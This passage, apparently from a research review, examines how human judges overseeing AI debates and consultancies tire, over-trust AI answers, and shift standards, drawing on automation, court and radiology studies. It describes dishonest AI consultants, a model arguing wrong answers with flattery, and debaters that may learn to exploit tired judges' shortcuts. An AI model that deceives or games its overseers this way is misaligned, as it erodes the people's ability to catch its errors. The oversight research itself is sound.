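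Other signs of effort did change. The researchers measured what share of the pairs of neighbouring words in a worker's consecutive tasks were distinct. This share fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. Most workers became only slightly more repetitive, but about 7% of the describers and 2% of the question writers settled into stock sentences that would fit almost any picture. These stock sentences were still true, so the workers' accuracy stayed high. A judge could similarly start always trusting the debater with more verified quotations, and would remain accurate for as long as that rule happened to work.

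These results come from a selected group. Hata and colleagues included only workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, which takes five to seven hours. Employers had approved at least 95% of these workers' earlier work on the platform, and the workers could stop whenever they were tired or bored.

The researchers' measure of time also limits what the results show about fatigue. They placed each task by how far along it came between the worker's first task and their last. For someone who worked on 30 evenings, each tenth of that span would average three whole evenings together. Accuracy could fall during every evening and recover overnight, and the curve would still be flat. The study is good evidence against a slow decline over months among people who stay, but it shows little about the last hour of a long day.

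In an experiment by Hata and colleagues, 1,134 people checked image descriptions. Some had to reach 96% accuracy to be paid and others 70%, and only half could see their score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups. Even workers who knew that 70% was enough did not slack off, which counts against the idea that people do as little as they can get away with. But of the 267 workers who had to reach 96% and could see their score, 200 stopped working once it fell below the requirement. When less accurate workers leave early, average accuracy among those who remain can hide the harm done by a long session.

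Checking a description took these workers a few seconds, so carelessness saved them very little time. A judge who skips half of every debate saves minutes on each case, so the temptation is greater. None of the annotation studies measured what people do when careful work takes that long.

### Why faster judging is ambiguous

The people who checked questions and answers for Hata's team went from spending 4.5 seconds on each to less than 3.4. Their accuracy rose slightly, so they seem to have become more skilled. In *The Neuro Patterns Prior to Error Responses in Long-Lasting Working Memory Task*, participants also became faster over a long session but made more errors. The researchers concluded that tired participants had switched to a strategy that took less effort. Response times alone would not distinguish the two groups.

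Slower judging is also ambiguous. A judge who takes longer and makes more errors is probably having trouble taking in the evidence. One who takes longer but stays accurate may be making up for tiredness with extra effort, which may not last. Either way, accuracy has to be measured on comparable debates, some of them hard, because a judge who reads only the first quotation will be fast and nearly always right if that quotation settles nine debates out of ten.

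Practice saves the most time at the beginning, and the times in Hata's data followed that pattern. The Setswana students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by batch 6. Most of this gain came between the first and second batches, while agreement was still high. When agreement fell sharply in batch 5, the students were no longer speeding up, and the tweets they disagreed about had taken them about as long as the others. Practice explains the early speed-up well, but something else must explain the later disagreement.

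For debates, researchers could also check whether the time a judge spends still depends on the material. An attentive judge should need longer for a 900-word transcript than for a 300-word one, and longer for a close case than for an obvious one. If times fall but these differences remain, the judge has probably become more efficient. A judge who spends two minutes on every case has more likely stopped reading.

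### Separating evidence from caution

For quick choices between two options, psychologists can do this more formally with a diffusion model. The model assumes that a person accumulates noisy evidence over time and responds when the running total reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. The rate at which useful evidence accumulates, v, measures how well the person extracts information. The distance between the boundaries, a, measures caution. A third parameter is the time spent on anything other than deciding, such as pressing a key.

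The parameter v is usually called the drift rate, but it is unrelated to drift in a judge's standard. *Cognitive Control of Working Memory* compares v to sensitivity (d′) in signal detection theory. Caution determines how much evidence a person wants before giving any answer, whereas the criterion (c) concerns readiness to give one answer rather than the other. The model represents a leaning toward one answer by starting the total closer to that answer's boundary.

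If the total starts midway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size of 1, then

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × (2 × accuracy − 1).

Wider boundaries make answers slower but more accurate, because the noise has longer to cancel out. A higher v makes answers both faster and more accurate. The table gives four examples, with times in seconds.

| | v | a | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
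|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 1.00 | 2.20 | 90% | 0.88 |
| Less cautious | 1.00 | 1.39 | 80% | 0.42 |
| Poorer at gathering evidence | 0.63 | 2.20 | 80% | 1.05 |
| Practised | 1.50 | 2.20 | 96% | 0.68 |

Someone who has become less cautious and someone who has become worse at gathering evidence lose the same 10 points of accuracy, but the first takes half as long as before and the second takes longer. The practised person is faster and more accurate than before. Researchers record whether each answer is correct and how long it takes, then find the values of *v* and *a* that best reproduce the results. Late in the session, a fall in *a* suggests that the person is saving effort, and a fall in *v* suggests that they are less able to use the evidence.

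*Test-Taking Motivation in Education Students* used such a model to study how effort changed over a series of tests, including mock exam questions with one correct and one incorrect option. Answering these questions is closer to judging than detecting flashes or tones is, but the model still fits debates poorly. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, a meta-analysis, lists four assumptions: evidence accumulates continuously, decisions have a single stage, the parameters stay constant, and responses are fast. In a debate, evidence arrives in separate pieces, and one quotation can reverse the judge's view. Judges reread passages, compare rounds and, in some protocols, ask questions. Useful evidence may come quickly in one round and hardly at all in the next. A judgment takes about nine minutes, and judges spend most of that time reading, which the model does not describe.

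It is less clear how slow a task can be before the model fails. *Vision for the blind* found that the standard version of the model had difficulty even with judgments about moving dots, because the visual evidence takes around 400 milliseconds to build up. But *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* applied the model to nine fast tasks and nine slow ones, and the slow ones included mazes and equations. The tutorial *Assessing cognitive processes with diffusion model analyses* advises researchers to check that a new kind of task meets the model's assumptions before interpreting the parameters.

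Oversight experiments also produce too few errors per person to estimate how long wrong answers take. At the error rate in Khan's debates, each half of a 47-case series would contain only about three. Researchers could instead give judges short blocks of yes-or-no questions at several points in the day. Each question would ask whether one quotation supports one claim and take a few seconds, so a judge could answer dozens in a block. A change in v or a between blocks would help to show whether the judge was losing the ability to use evidence or the patience to wait for it, though a judge might stay careful on these quick questions long after starting to skim debates.

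## Growing reliance on the AI's answer

A judge who puts in less effort still has to give an answer, and in a consultancy they can accept the AI's answer without further work. But judges may also accept more of the AI's answers because they have come to trust it, which can happen even when they are alert.

### Two acceptance rates

How often a judge agrees with the AI is a poor measure of reliance, because agreeing with a right answer is good judging. It is better to measure two rates. Let A_R be the share of the AI's right answers that the judge accepts, and A_W the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance. In the terms of signal detection theory, A_R is one minus the false-alarm rate and A_W is one minus the hit rate. If the AI is right in a share s of cases, then

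agreement = s × A_R + (1 − s) × A_W

accuracy = s × A_R + (1 − s) × (1 − A_W).

Suppose an AI consultant is right half the time. Early in the day, the judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. By evening, the judge accepts 85% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. Agreement has risen from 60% to 70%, while accuracy has fallen from 70% to 65%. The judge's sensitivity (d′) has dropped from 1.10 to 0.91, which means the judge is somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The criterion (c) has risen from 0.29 to 0.58, which means the judge is much more reluctant to object.

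With a better AI, the judge's overall accuracy would hide the change, as it does whenever AI errors are rare. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy rises from 78% to 81%, even though the share of AI errors the judge catches falls from 60% to 45%. In this example, the judge's accuracy rises only if the AI is right more than 75% of the time.

Where researchers report only agreement and accuracy, a reader can often recover the two rates. If the judge chooses between two options and s is known,

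A_R = [accuracy + agreement − (1 − s)] / 2s

A_W = [agreement − accuracy + (1 − s)] / 2(1 − s).

### When a check is worth the trouble

Judges who want to get the answer right, but also want to save effort, should check the AI's answer when

(1 − r) × q × V > C.

Here r is how reliable the judge thinks the AI is, q is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, V is the loss the judge avoids by catching an error, and C is the time and effort the check takes.

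Suppose a two-minute check feels like $1 worth of effort and finds 60% of errors, and catching an error is worth $10 to the judge. A judge who thinks the AI is right 70% of the time expects to gain 0.3 × 0.6 × $10 = $1.80 from a check, so the judge checks. After a long run of good answers, the same judge may think the AI is right 90% of the time. The expected gain falls to $0.60, and the judge stops checking. A judge who still thinks the AI is right 70% of the time also stops if tiredness makes the check feel like $2 worth of effort.

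Of the two causes, only the rise in the cost of checking is fatigue. A night's sleep should bring that cost back down without reducing the judge's trust in the AI, whereas finding an error should reduce the trust but not the cost. Trust that a judge builds up in the morning could also make a little tiredness in the afternoon much more damaging. A judge who has come to think that the AI is right 80% of the time expects $1.20 from a check, so a 20% rise in cost is enough to remove the gain. At 70%, the cost would have to rise by 80%. Tiredness can also lower q, if the judge reads the evidence but takes less of it in.

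V is the judge's own loss from the error, which may be far smaller than the developer's. A judge paid by the hour regardless of score may lose little more than professional pride. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns organisations that motivating people to stay vigilant costs more as AI errors become rarer, and the rule gives an idea of how much more. With the figures above, a judge needs to value a caught error at about $5.60 to keep checking an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, and at about $167 if the AI is wrong 1% of the time.

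People who use AI tools describe something close to this calculation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants reported checking less when the stakes seemed low or time was short, and repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile. One participant recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". These are self-reports, and some participants had not noticed at the time that they had stopped checking properly, so the weighing is not always deliberate.

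The rule treats a check as all or nothing, but a judge can also check for longer or shorter. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models checking time as a choice, and shows that a lower believed error rate always means less of it. In the simplest case, each minute of checking catches the same fraction of the errors that are still undetected. The best checking time is then

t = (1/λ) × ln[λ(1 − r)V / k],

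where λ is the rate at which checking finds errors and k is the cost per minute. If λ(1 − r)V is no more than k, the judge should not check at all. The table keeps V at $10 and sets λ at 0.5, so that two minutes of checking find about 60% of errors, as before.

| | Real error rate | Believed error rate | Cost per minute | Checking time | Wrong answers accepted, out of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
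| At the start | 30% | 30% | $0.50 | 2.2 minutes | 10% |
| The AI has improved | 15% | 15% | $0.50 | 0.8 minutes | 10% |
| The judge trusts it too much | 30% | 15% | $0.50 | 0.8 minutes | 20% |
| The judge is tired | 30% | 30% | $1.00 | 0.8 minutes | 20% |

Logs of checking times would be identical for the last three rows. In one row, the judge checks less because less checking is needed, and lets through the same number of errors as before. In the other two, the judge lets through twice as many, because of over-trust in one and fatigue in the other. Distinguishing these two cases would require an intervention, such as giving the judge a rest or revealing some of the AI's mistakes, because their error counts are the same.

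These figures depend on how the number of errors found changes with checking time. *Counting the Bandages* also uses detection curves on which early minutes of checking find more errors than later ones, or fewer. With these curves, slightly more errors get through when the AI is better, even if the worker judges its reliability correctly. The harm from over-trust depends less on the choice of curve. Over-trusting workers were faster and did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, and did no better in the other. These results are theoretical, and the paper offers them as predictions for others to test.

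### Complacency with older kinds of automation

Psychologists studied the same problem in cockpits long before language models existed. They call it complacency when people monitor an automated system less closely than its failures warrant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Their participants supervised an automated monitoring system in a flight simulation while doing other tasks by hand. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The first group had apparently come to believe, because the automation was consistent, that they could turn their attention to other things.

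When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant. This is encouraging for studies like Khan's, where a judge's only task is to assess one transcript, but less so for someone who supervises several AI agents at once or answers messages between rounds of an interactive debate.

The experiment also helps separate complacency from general tiredness. Both groups had worked on the same tasks for the same length of time, so time on task alone cannot explain why one group missed more failures. But the difference took time to appear, so a session too short to cause fatigue could also be too short for complacency to develop.

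*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covers complacency and automation bias, which is the tendency to go along with a decision aid. Automation bias produces omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not point it out, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. A judge who accepts a dishonest consultant's answer makes a commission error. The review finds complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If that carries over to judging arguments, a week of training like the one Khan's recruits received would not protect judges.

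It is uncertain, though, whether findings about operators who monitor gauges carry over to people who judge AI answers. An operator who trusts a gauge stops looking at it, whereas a judge nearly always has some text to read, which may contain signs that the AI is wrong. However, the AI can also argue for its answer, which may persuade the judge to accept a mistake.

### Reliance on language models over repeated trials

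Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, followed students' reliance on an AI through five successive conversations. The students first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for one group of students, right half the time for another and always wrong for a third. In the fifth, it argued against an answer that the student had given but felt unsure about. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment but not in another. The table shows how many students adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

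| Model's record so far | Students told the correct answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

When students got no feedback, a model that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had never been wrong, and their reliance did not change from one conversation to the next. Trust was high from the start, although the researchers had expected students to be wary at first and gain trust gradually. Only evidence of mistakes clearly reduced trust. Among students who got feedback and had the always-wrong model, the share who switched to its answer when it disagreed with them fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth.

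In the fifth conversation of the experiment with feedback, the students could barely tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. They adopted its answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their accuracy on these questions was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

The two experiments took place at different times, with different students, so Jones and colleagues ran a third in which they randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The last question was one that students had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the model always argued that they were wrong. With feedback, the model with a perfect record persuaded 67% of students and the always-wrong model persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference. Confidence protected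 students to some extent, but those without feedback still could not use the model's track record to decide whether to trust it.

The conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, or about six minutes for all five. That is far too short for fatigue, so these experiments are useful for studying trust on its own. They show no sign that repeated use alone makes people rely more on an AI. If judges who get no feedback, like those in Khan's test phase, accepted more and more wrong answers during a long day, tiredness would therefore be a somewhat better explanation than growing trust. It would be only somewhat better because five conversations are few compared with 47 cases, and a judge who starts out accepting nine answers in ten has little room to become more trusting.

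The design also removed one way that trust can grow without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people use their own confidence to judge an adviser, and trust one who agrees with them when they feel sure. This works as long as people are usually right when they feel sure. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student had been confidently wrong on half of them, and the model agreed with the student on exactly half, so agreement carried no information. Someone who checks an AI's work in their own field can constantly compare its answers with their own firm opinions. A judge who has not read the story has few firm opinions, and so probably gets much less of this evidence.

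Longer sessions have produced a pattern that looks more like fatigue. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) watched 13 people from an industrial research laboratory correct faulty plans that a language model had written for a team of AI agents. Each person worked through eight problems, and visits lasted 70 to 171 minutes. Participants carefully checked intermediate results early on but later accepted plausible-looking output without verifying it, although their trust in some of the AI features had grown only through using them. They were not naive users, having rated their trust in language models at 3.6 out of 7 and their habit of verifying answers at 5.3 before the study.

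He and colleagues attribute the decline in checking to fatigue and call the combination of growing trust and fatigue a "Trust-Fatigue Paradox". Under the checking rule there is no paradox, since greater trust and greater tiredness both reduce checking. But trust and tiredness grew together, as did participants' familiarity with the software and the types of problem, so their effects are hard to separate. The finding rests on observation and on what participants said as they worked. The study did not count checks per problem or include a rest period to see whether checking recovered. It is good evidence that careful people check less within a couple of hours, but it provides only weak evidence of the cause.

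The form of the AI's help may matter too. Nicolas Spatola, who studies how people use automated advice, reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that people in his own experiments came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the direct-answer systems later went wrong, people who had come to rely on them were less able to notice even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, but it suggests that judges should see the evidence before a consultant's answer, or commit to their own view first, as Carro's participants did.

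### Two hours in which reliance fell

Reliance fell when 131 psychology students spent two hours operating four simulated military drones. Their main work was two tasks involving images that arrived roughly once a minute. In one, they counted green diamonds among other shapes. In the other, they decided whether an automated system had correctly marked enemy tanks, which differed only slightly from friendly ones. The system recommended an answer each time, and the student confirmed or changed it. Its recommendations were right 60% of the time for about half of the students and 87% for the rest.

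In the tank task, students confirmed fewer of the system's recommendations as time went on, especially when it was unreliable, although the researchers had predicted that tired students would save effort by relying on it more. Given how accurate the system was, students relied on it too much at first and too little by the end. The counting task showed no clear trend. The students were certainly getting tired or bored: their engagement dropped sharply, they left more images unprocessed after 45 minutes, and with the less reliable system their accuracy on tanks was lower for an hour before it recovered in the last 15 minutes.

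This experiment measured agreement, which combines the two acceptance rates. A fall in agreement could be an improvement if students were rejecting more of the wrong recommendations. But the formula for A_R shows that A_R must have fallen during any stretch when agreement and accuracy were both lower than at the start, which means students were then rejecting more of the right recommendations.

The researchers suggest that weighing the system's advice felt like an extra task, and that tired students dropped it. This makes sense because students had 20 seconds to deal with the image on the screen, and deciding for themselves took little longer than pressing the button. In a consultancy, deciding for oneself means several minutes of reading, while accepting the AI's answer takes seconds. People who want to save effort may do whatever is easiest, which would mean ignoring the AI in the first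 setting and accepting its answer in the second. This explanation fits a 2012 finding by Neubauer and colleagues that fatigued drivers in a simulator were more likely to switch on the automation, which was the easy option for them.

Students may also have come to rely less on the poor system because they learned that it was unreliable. Errors in four cases out of ten are quickly noticeable, and people in pilot tests did notice the difference in reliability. Wickens and Dixon had concluded from 20 earlier studies that automation below about 70% reliability is worse than none, so students with the poor system had good reason to ignore it. But learning cannot be the whole explanation, because reliance on the system for tanks also declined, though less, among students whose system was right 87% of the time and who would have done well to accept all its answers.

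Nobody has yet compared the two arrangements directly. An experiment could give judges the same consultancies in two formats. In the first, accepting the AI's answer takes a click and rejecting it takes a written paragraph; the second reverses this. If fatigue makes people choose the easier action, acceptance should rise during the session in the first format and fall in the second.

### What a tired judge can follow in a debate

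In a debate, one of the two AI debaters is always wrong, so even a judge who trusts AI completely has to choose between them. The opponent also does part of the checking. When a debater points out that a quotation comes from a different scene, the error becomes easier to find and takes less effort to look for, which raises q and lowers C. This helps only if the judge reads the reply.

A judge who does not want to weigh the arguments can still take a shortcut, such as choosing the debater who writes more, sounds more confident or has more verified quotations. Most of Khan's judges relied mainly on quotations, which is sensible but becomes risky if they count the quotations without reading them.

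The track record of the cue the judge uses as a shortcut then matters more than the AI's, and r in the checking rule becomes how reliable the judge believes that cue to be. Suppose the debater with more verified quotations is right in 70% of debates, and a judge who reads everything is right in 88%, whichever way the quotations point. If the judge starts to decide 30% of debates by counting quotations, overall accuracy falls only to about 83%. But accuracy falls to 62% in debates where the count favours the wrong side, and rises to 92% where it favours the right side. Reliance on a cue should therefore also be measured with two rates, one for debates where the cue is right and one for debates where it is wrong. A researcher who separates the debates needs far fewer cases to see the change.

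There is reasonable evidence that people use such cues with AI in general. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as signs that an answer was accurate. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, how the model talked to people evidently accounted for part of its persuasiveness. A conversation was much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer (42% against 17% in the third experiment), and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

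*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) offers a theory of why this happens. Readers make a quick check of every message, and begin a slower, more effortful check only when the quick one raises enough doubt. Fluency and confidence are useful signs of reliability in human speakers, who risk their reputation if they are wrong. An AI can sound fluent and confident without that risk, so its mistakes pass the quick check. Fatigue would presumably raise the amount of doubt needed to start the slower check, but nobody has tested this extension of the theory on judges.

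Debate might weaken some of these cues. When two copies of the same model argue, both sound fluent and confident, so fluency alone gives little reason to prefer one. Differences in length are also small when the rules cap each turn, as Khan's and Carro's did. Quotations are harder to equalise, because the story may contain more sentences that seem to favour one side. But if a developer trains debaters on the verdicts of tired judges, the training will reward whatever tired judges respond to, and the debaters may learn to supply more of it.

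The studies of fluency and citations concern people using ordinary AI assistants, and none of the debate experiments described so far reports whether judges relied more on surface cues late in a session. Khan's data could provide a first test, because the transcripts show each argument's length and number of verified quotations. A researcher who also knew when each judgment was made could compare early and late accuracy in the debates where the side with longer arguments or more verified quotations was wrong.

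## Shifts in the judge's standard within a day and across sessions

A judge who reads every argument carefully can still demand more evidence on Friday than on Monday. The best-known explanation for this is decision fatigue. In *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) define it as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up. Most versions of the idea predict that tired people fall back on a default, usually the option that changes nothing or carries the least risk. In a consultancy, that might mean accepting the AI's answer, or rejecting it if the instructions stress caution.

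### The parole study and its critics

The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which covers 1,112 rulings made over 50 days by eight experienced court judges on two Israeli parole boards. A mid-morning snack and a lunch break divided each day into three stretches. The share of prisoners' requests that the judges granted fell from about 65% at the start of each stretch to nearly zero by the end, then jumped back to about 65% after the break.

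Danziger's team treated rejection as the default because it leaves the prisoner's situation unchanged. Rejection also seemed to be the easier choice, since rejections took an average of 5.2 minutes and had written verdicts averaging 47 words, compared with 7.4 minutes and 90 words for favourable rulings. The number of cases already decided predicted rejection better than the minutes elapsed, which hints that making decisions tires people more than the passing of time does. But the two measures rise together, so their effects are hard to separate.

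This reading holds only if stronger cases did not systematically come first. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order depended on when lawyers arrived, and that the court judge chose when to break without knowing the details of the next case. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011) that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each stretch, and they win parole less often. In their reply, Danziger's team showed that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation, but they did not say whether it was still as steep.

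Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, raised a different problem by simulating a court judge who never tires or makes errors, but who will not start a case that looks too long to finish before the break. The simulated curve looked much like the real one. Favourable rulings take longer, so the judge is more likely to put them off. With five minutes left, by Glöckner's figures, only 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, against 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all requests succeed, only about one in eight of the cases that fit would be favourable. The judge then hears the postponed case first after the break, which raises the success rate just after it.

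Glöckner's explanation depends on court judges guessing how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Without that foresight, the decline disappeared, and it returned only when he copied two other features of the original data: a slight correlation between successive rulings and the removal of the last 5% of cases in each stretch. Time planning could explain much of the pattern, but he does not show that it was the actual cause.

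The same artefact can appear in oversight data. If a judge opens a long debate just before dinner and leaves it for the morning, the last cases finished that day will be shorter than average. Khan's judges worked in their own time, so a plot of accuracy against position could mislead even with the questions shuffled. Fixing the list of cases for each session in advance prevents this.

Danziger's team suggested that the court judges had become mentally depleted. This explanation relies on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control and effortful choice draw on one limited store. In the usual experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control, another does an easier version, and both then do a second demanding task. Glöckner reports that when 23 laboratories ran such an experiment with 2,142 people, the groups differed on the second task by 0.04 standard deviations,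 which was not significantly different from zero. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2021) also found no significant difference across 36 laboratories, with a gap of 0.06. However, Junhua Dang and colleagues (2021) found a small but significant difference of 0.10 across 12 laboratories.

Glöckner converts the parole decline to the same scale and gets 1.96. The gap between this and the laboratory effect is very large, even allowing for the fact that a laboratory task lasts minutes and a day of hearings lasts hours. Either something other than depletion caused most of the parole pattern, or the laboratory tasks capture little of what tires people at work.

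### Larger tests in courts and clinics

Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, examined 96,318 hearings in a large American city, at which 41 court judges decided whether to release defendants before trial without conditions. Adjusted for the charge, the defendant's record and other differences, the release rate fell by about 6 percentage points between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., and again between 6 p.m. and 9:15 p.m. It did not recover after lunch or dinner but stayed flat for the rest of each shift. Fatigue explains this pattern poorly, because it should lift after a meal break of more than an hour.

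For 39,157 of the hearings, Shroff and Vamvourellis also knew what the prosecutor had requested. These hearings resemble a consultancy, because the court judge hears a recommendation and can adopt it with little effort. Neither the hour nor the meal affected how often court judges followed the prosecutor's recommendation. The measure of agreement was coarse, though, since a court judge who set a small bail counted as agreeing with a prosecutor who had requested a large one.

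Medical evidence for such shifts looks weaker than it once did. One study found that surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients they saw in a half-day and 20% of the last. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) covered about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish telephone helpline and found that their advice became more cautious as time since their last break increased. Two researchers from the surgeon study later joined a much stricter test, which found no such effect.

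*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) tested for decision fatigue in 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. The nurses rated how urgently each caller needed to be seen, from 0 to 4. Half of the calls lasted less than 6.6 minutes, and a nurse took about 21 in a normal shift, a pace close to that of someone judging debates all day. A journal accepted the team's predictions and analysis plan before the researchers had access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would more often give their own most common rating for that type of complaint, and would rate calls as more urgent because sending someone to a doctor is the safe choice.

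The main comparison used the early afternoon, when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. Both groups drew calls from the same queue, practically at random. The morning nurses' odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher, with a 95% interval from 6% lower to 20% higher. Their urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher, with an interval from zero to 0.10. In a second comparison, of calls just before and just after breaks, both differences were small and in the opposite direction.

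Andersson and colleagues report that all four tests favoured "no effect" by a factor of more than 22, but that factor exaggerates the strength of the evidence. Their analysis compared no effect with a hypothesis under which a change of 10 points would be unremarkable, although the scale only runs from 0 to 4. A small real change fits that hypothesis badly. If the alternative had been a change of around 0.1 points, the urgency ratings from the overlapping shifts would have favoured an effect by roughly three to one. The intervals are a better guide, and they are consistent with a small change in the nurses' standard over a working day, but not with one close to the size of the parole result.

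In the same data, nurses gave the top rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 19.3% at around 6 p.m. Andersson's team attributes the rise mainly to different callers and to the opening hours of local clinics, but a researcher could easily have interpreted it as decision fatigue.

These calls had no known right answers, so the study tested whether the nurses' standard had shifted, not whether their ratings were accurate. A tired nurse who overrated some calls and underrated as many others would have left the average unchanged. For oversight, the result makes a large, general shift towards the default within a single day unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about missed errors.

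### False alarms among radiologists

Radiologists' readings of screening mammograms can be checked against right answers, and the work resembles checking AI outputs in that most cases are fine and a few are not. Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations*, analysed 197 reading assessments in which a third of the cases were malignant. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly passes, was 82.74% between 8 and 10 a.m., 71.70% between 10 a.m. and noon, 81.39% in the middle of the afternoon and 73.95% after 4 p.m.

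Readers looking for cancer had a false-alarm rate of 17% in the early morning and 28% in the late morning. In vigilance experiments, by contrast, people grow more reluctant to report what they are looking for (their criterion, c, rises). Neither the share of cancers found nor an overall measure of accuracy changed significantly, so it is hard to say whether the late-morning readers were more willing to report cancer or worse at telling it from healthy tissue. A judge who changed in the same way would reject more of the AI's correct answers.

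Mou and colleagues cite these figures as an example of experts whose reliability changes over time. But the study behind them seems to have compared different readers at different hours, rather than following the same readers through the day. It adjusted for experience and specialist training, but readers who chose an 11 a.m. slot may have differed in other ways. Time of day is also a poor measure of time on task, because a radiologist reading at 11 a.m. may have been at work for three hours or for ten minutes.

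Other studies of time of day have conflicting results. *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection* found no significant difference between groups in specificity or in the share of cancers found. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America describes a study of about 100,000 screening examinations in Rhode Island. Among radiologists with five years of experience or less who were reading three-dimensional mammograms, the odds of calling a patient back rose by 11.5% with every hour of the day, which would more than double the odds over eight hours.

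Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found the opposite trend in a much larger study, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, which followed 148 Norwegian radiologists through 2.9 million ordinary screening readings. They recorded each reading's position in its batch (a run of readings without a 15-minute break) and adjusted for the time of day. The table gives their estimates, with d′ and c calculated from them.

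| Position in batch | Cancers flagged | Healthy cases flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

The radiologists became more reluctant to flag cases as a batch went on. They flagged fewer cancers and fewer healthy cases, while their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. Their median reading time also fell, from 35 seconds at the 10th reading to 23 at the 150th, but Backmann's team estimates that this accounted for only 17% of the decline in cancers flagged.

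Two features of the data weaken this conclusion slightly. Two radiologists read every examination, and the study counted only cancers that at least one of them had flagged, so the true detection rates were lower. Colleagues also seem to have told readers about some suspicious cases in advance, and readers took these first. Backmann and colleagues therefore excluded the first three readings of each batch from the model, but the practice may still have left fewer cancers for later in the batch.

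The two largest effects may point in opposite directions because cancer was much more common in one study than in the other. Cancers made up a third of Alshabibi's cases but about one in 200 of the Norwegian readings, and people are more reluctant to report a target when it is rare. Researchers who study drift using consultancies that are wrong half the time could therefore miss this shift toward reporting less.

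### The influence of the previous case

A judge's standard can also shift from one case to the next and back again. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant after granting asylum to the previous one. Loan officers in an experiment in India showed the same tendency, most strongly when their pay depended little on accuracy. Baseball umpires were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike after calling one on the previous pitch, and the effect was larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone. Cameras record where each pitch went, so the researchers could tell that this tendency produced wrong calls.

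Chen and his co-authors favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation, in which people expect chance to even out quickly, so after one strong applicant they expect a weak one. They could not fully rule out a contrast effect, in which a decent case looks poor beside an excellent one. Experience and incentives for accuracy both reduced the effect they found. Judges of AI arguments are vulnerable to both biases. Someone who has accepted three consultants in a row may feel that a liar is due, and a mediocre argument may seem worse straight after a brilliant one.

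Khan's data would allow a test, because in a shuffled list the previous case carries almost no information about the next. The test needs one correction. A judge who accepts k of n answers has only k − 1 acceptances left among the other n − 1 cases. Even with no dependence at all, the acceptance rate after an acceptance will therefore be lower, on average, than the rate after a rejection, by

1 / (n − 1).

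For a judge with 47 cases, this is 2.2 percentage points, nearly as large as the effect among asylum judges. Reshuffling each judge's decisions many times shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.

When cases are not in random order, similar cases may cluster and hide the effect. In the parole data, a court judge was more likely to rule favourably after already making many favourable rulings that day, perhaps because the cases were stronger on some days.

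### Essay markers over days and weeks

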